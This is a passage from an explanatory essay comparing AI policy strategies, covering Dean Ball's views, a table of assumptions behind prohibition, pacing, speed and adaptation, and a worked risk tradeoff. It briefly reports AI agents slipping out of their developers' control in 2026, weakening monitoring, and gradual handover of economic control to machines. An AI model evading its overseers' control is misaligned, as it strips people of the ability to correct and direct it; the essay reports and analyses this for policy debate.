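He worried that early rules are hard to undo. A government might, for example, prepare for rogue AI when the greater danger was a concentration of power, or create a regulator that the industry or a professional lobby then captured. One of his technical examples is that nobody knows how future models will learn on the job. Results from a test before release might still apply a year later if the model learns by keeping long notes, but not if it learns by changing its own weights, because the tested model would no longer exist.

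He therefore wanted governments to begin with measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, defences against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks, and encryption that quantum computers can't break. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes, but supported the milder SB 53 a year later because new reasoning models had impressed him.

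Adapting to AI works when harm arrives gradually and people can correct it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If AI began to improve itself within months, a government that waited for the problem to become clear could understand it too late.

Ball's own views changed within a year. By September 2026 he was writing that human experts could not, or soon would not be able to, give robust assurances about frontier systems, and calling for international coordination. In October he gave a lecture at Harvard, published as *The Silent Consensus*, on how market competition could push people to hand control of the economy to machines one sensible decision at a time. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, his remedies included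 limiting the power of AI systems, restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. These are far from low-regret measures. The Salient suspects that they would give a monopoly to a few companies, including his employer. A kinder reading is that Ball followed his own advice to wait for evidence and then act. Even so, the European Union took three years to pass a law, about three times as long as Ball took to change his mind.

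### What each strategy assumes

| Strategy | Difficulty of alignment | Conduct of rivals | Verification | Risk and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Too hard to solve in time, and failure is permanent | Other states will stop because they fear the same outcome | Inspectors can find small secret projects for many years | Almost no risk of extinction is acceptable, and states can use strong powers of inspection responsibly |
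| Pacing | Hard, but more time helps | Leading developers will match each other, and China will join or stay behind | Outsiders can measure progress inside companies | Some risk is acceptable once developers meet a standard, and somebody can set that standard honestly |
| Speed | Manageable, or loss of control is unlikely | China will not slow down | Too weak to rely on | Falling behind is worse than the danger from one's own systems |
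| Adaptation | Uncertain, but failures will give warning | Less important, since good defences work against anyone's AI | Needed only for modest duties such as reporting | Bad laws that last are worse than a delay, and interest groups will capture strong regulators |

The first three columns of assumptions are mostly about facts, so evidence could narrow the disagreement. Embedded evaluators could show whether monitoring is getting worse as quickly as Pachocki believes. Engineers can build the devices that would check compliance with an agreement, and others can try to defeat them. China's conduct is harder to predict, but its response to an American offer with a date and a method of checking would be better evidence than speeches.

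More evidence would not settle how much risk is acceptable. To use invented figures, suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A ten-year delay would then lead to 60 million preventable deaths. If the delay also cut the chance of human extinction from 10 per cent to 2, it would save an expected 640 million of the eight billion people alive today. If it cut the chance only from 1 per cent to 0.5, it would save an expected 40 million, fewer than would die because of it. Evidence could help resolve a dispute about these numbers. But someone who also counts the generations that would never be born would accept the delay in both cases, and someone who thinks no company may gamble with other people's lives would reject the calculation altogether.

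People who share the same fears about AI can disagree about whether to trust governments. Miotti and Reason both warn of AI that nobody can restrain. Miotti looks to governments to prevent it, while Reason argues that slowing AI by regulation or handing control of it to the state is itself dangerous, and would rather train AI systems to refuse to spy on citizens or kill innocent people. Miotti can point to OpenAI and Anthropic losing control of their own agents in 2026, and Reason to the Commerce Department taking Anthropic's best models offline that year with a private letter and no published standard.
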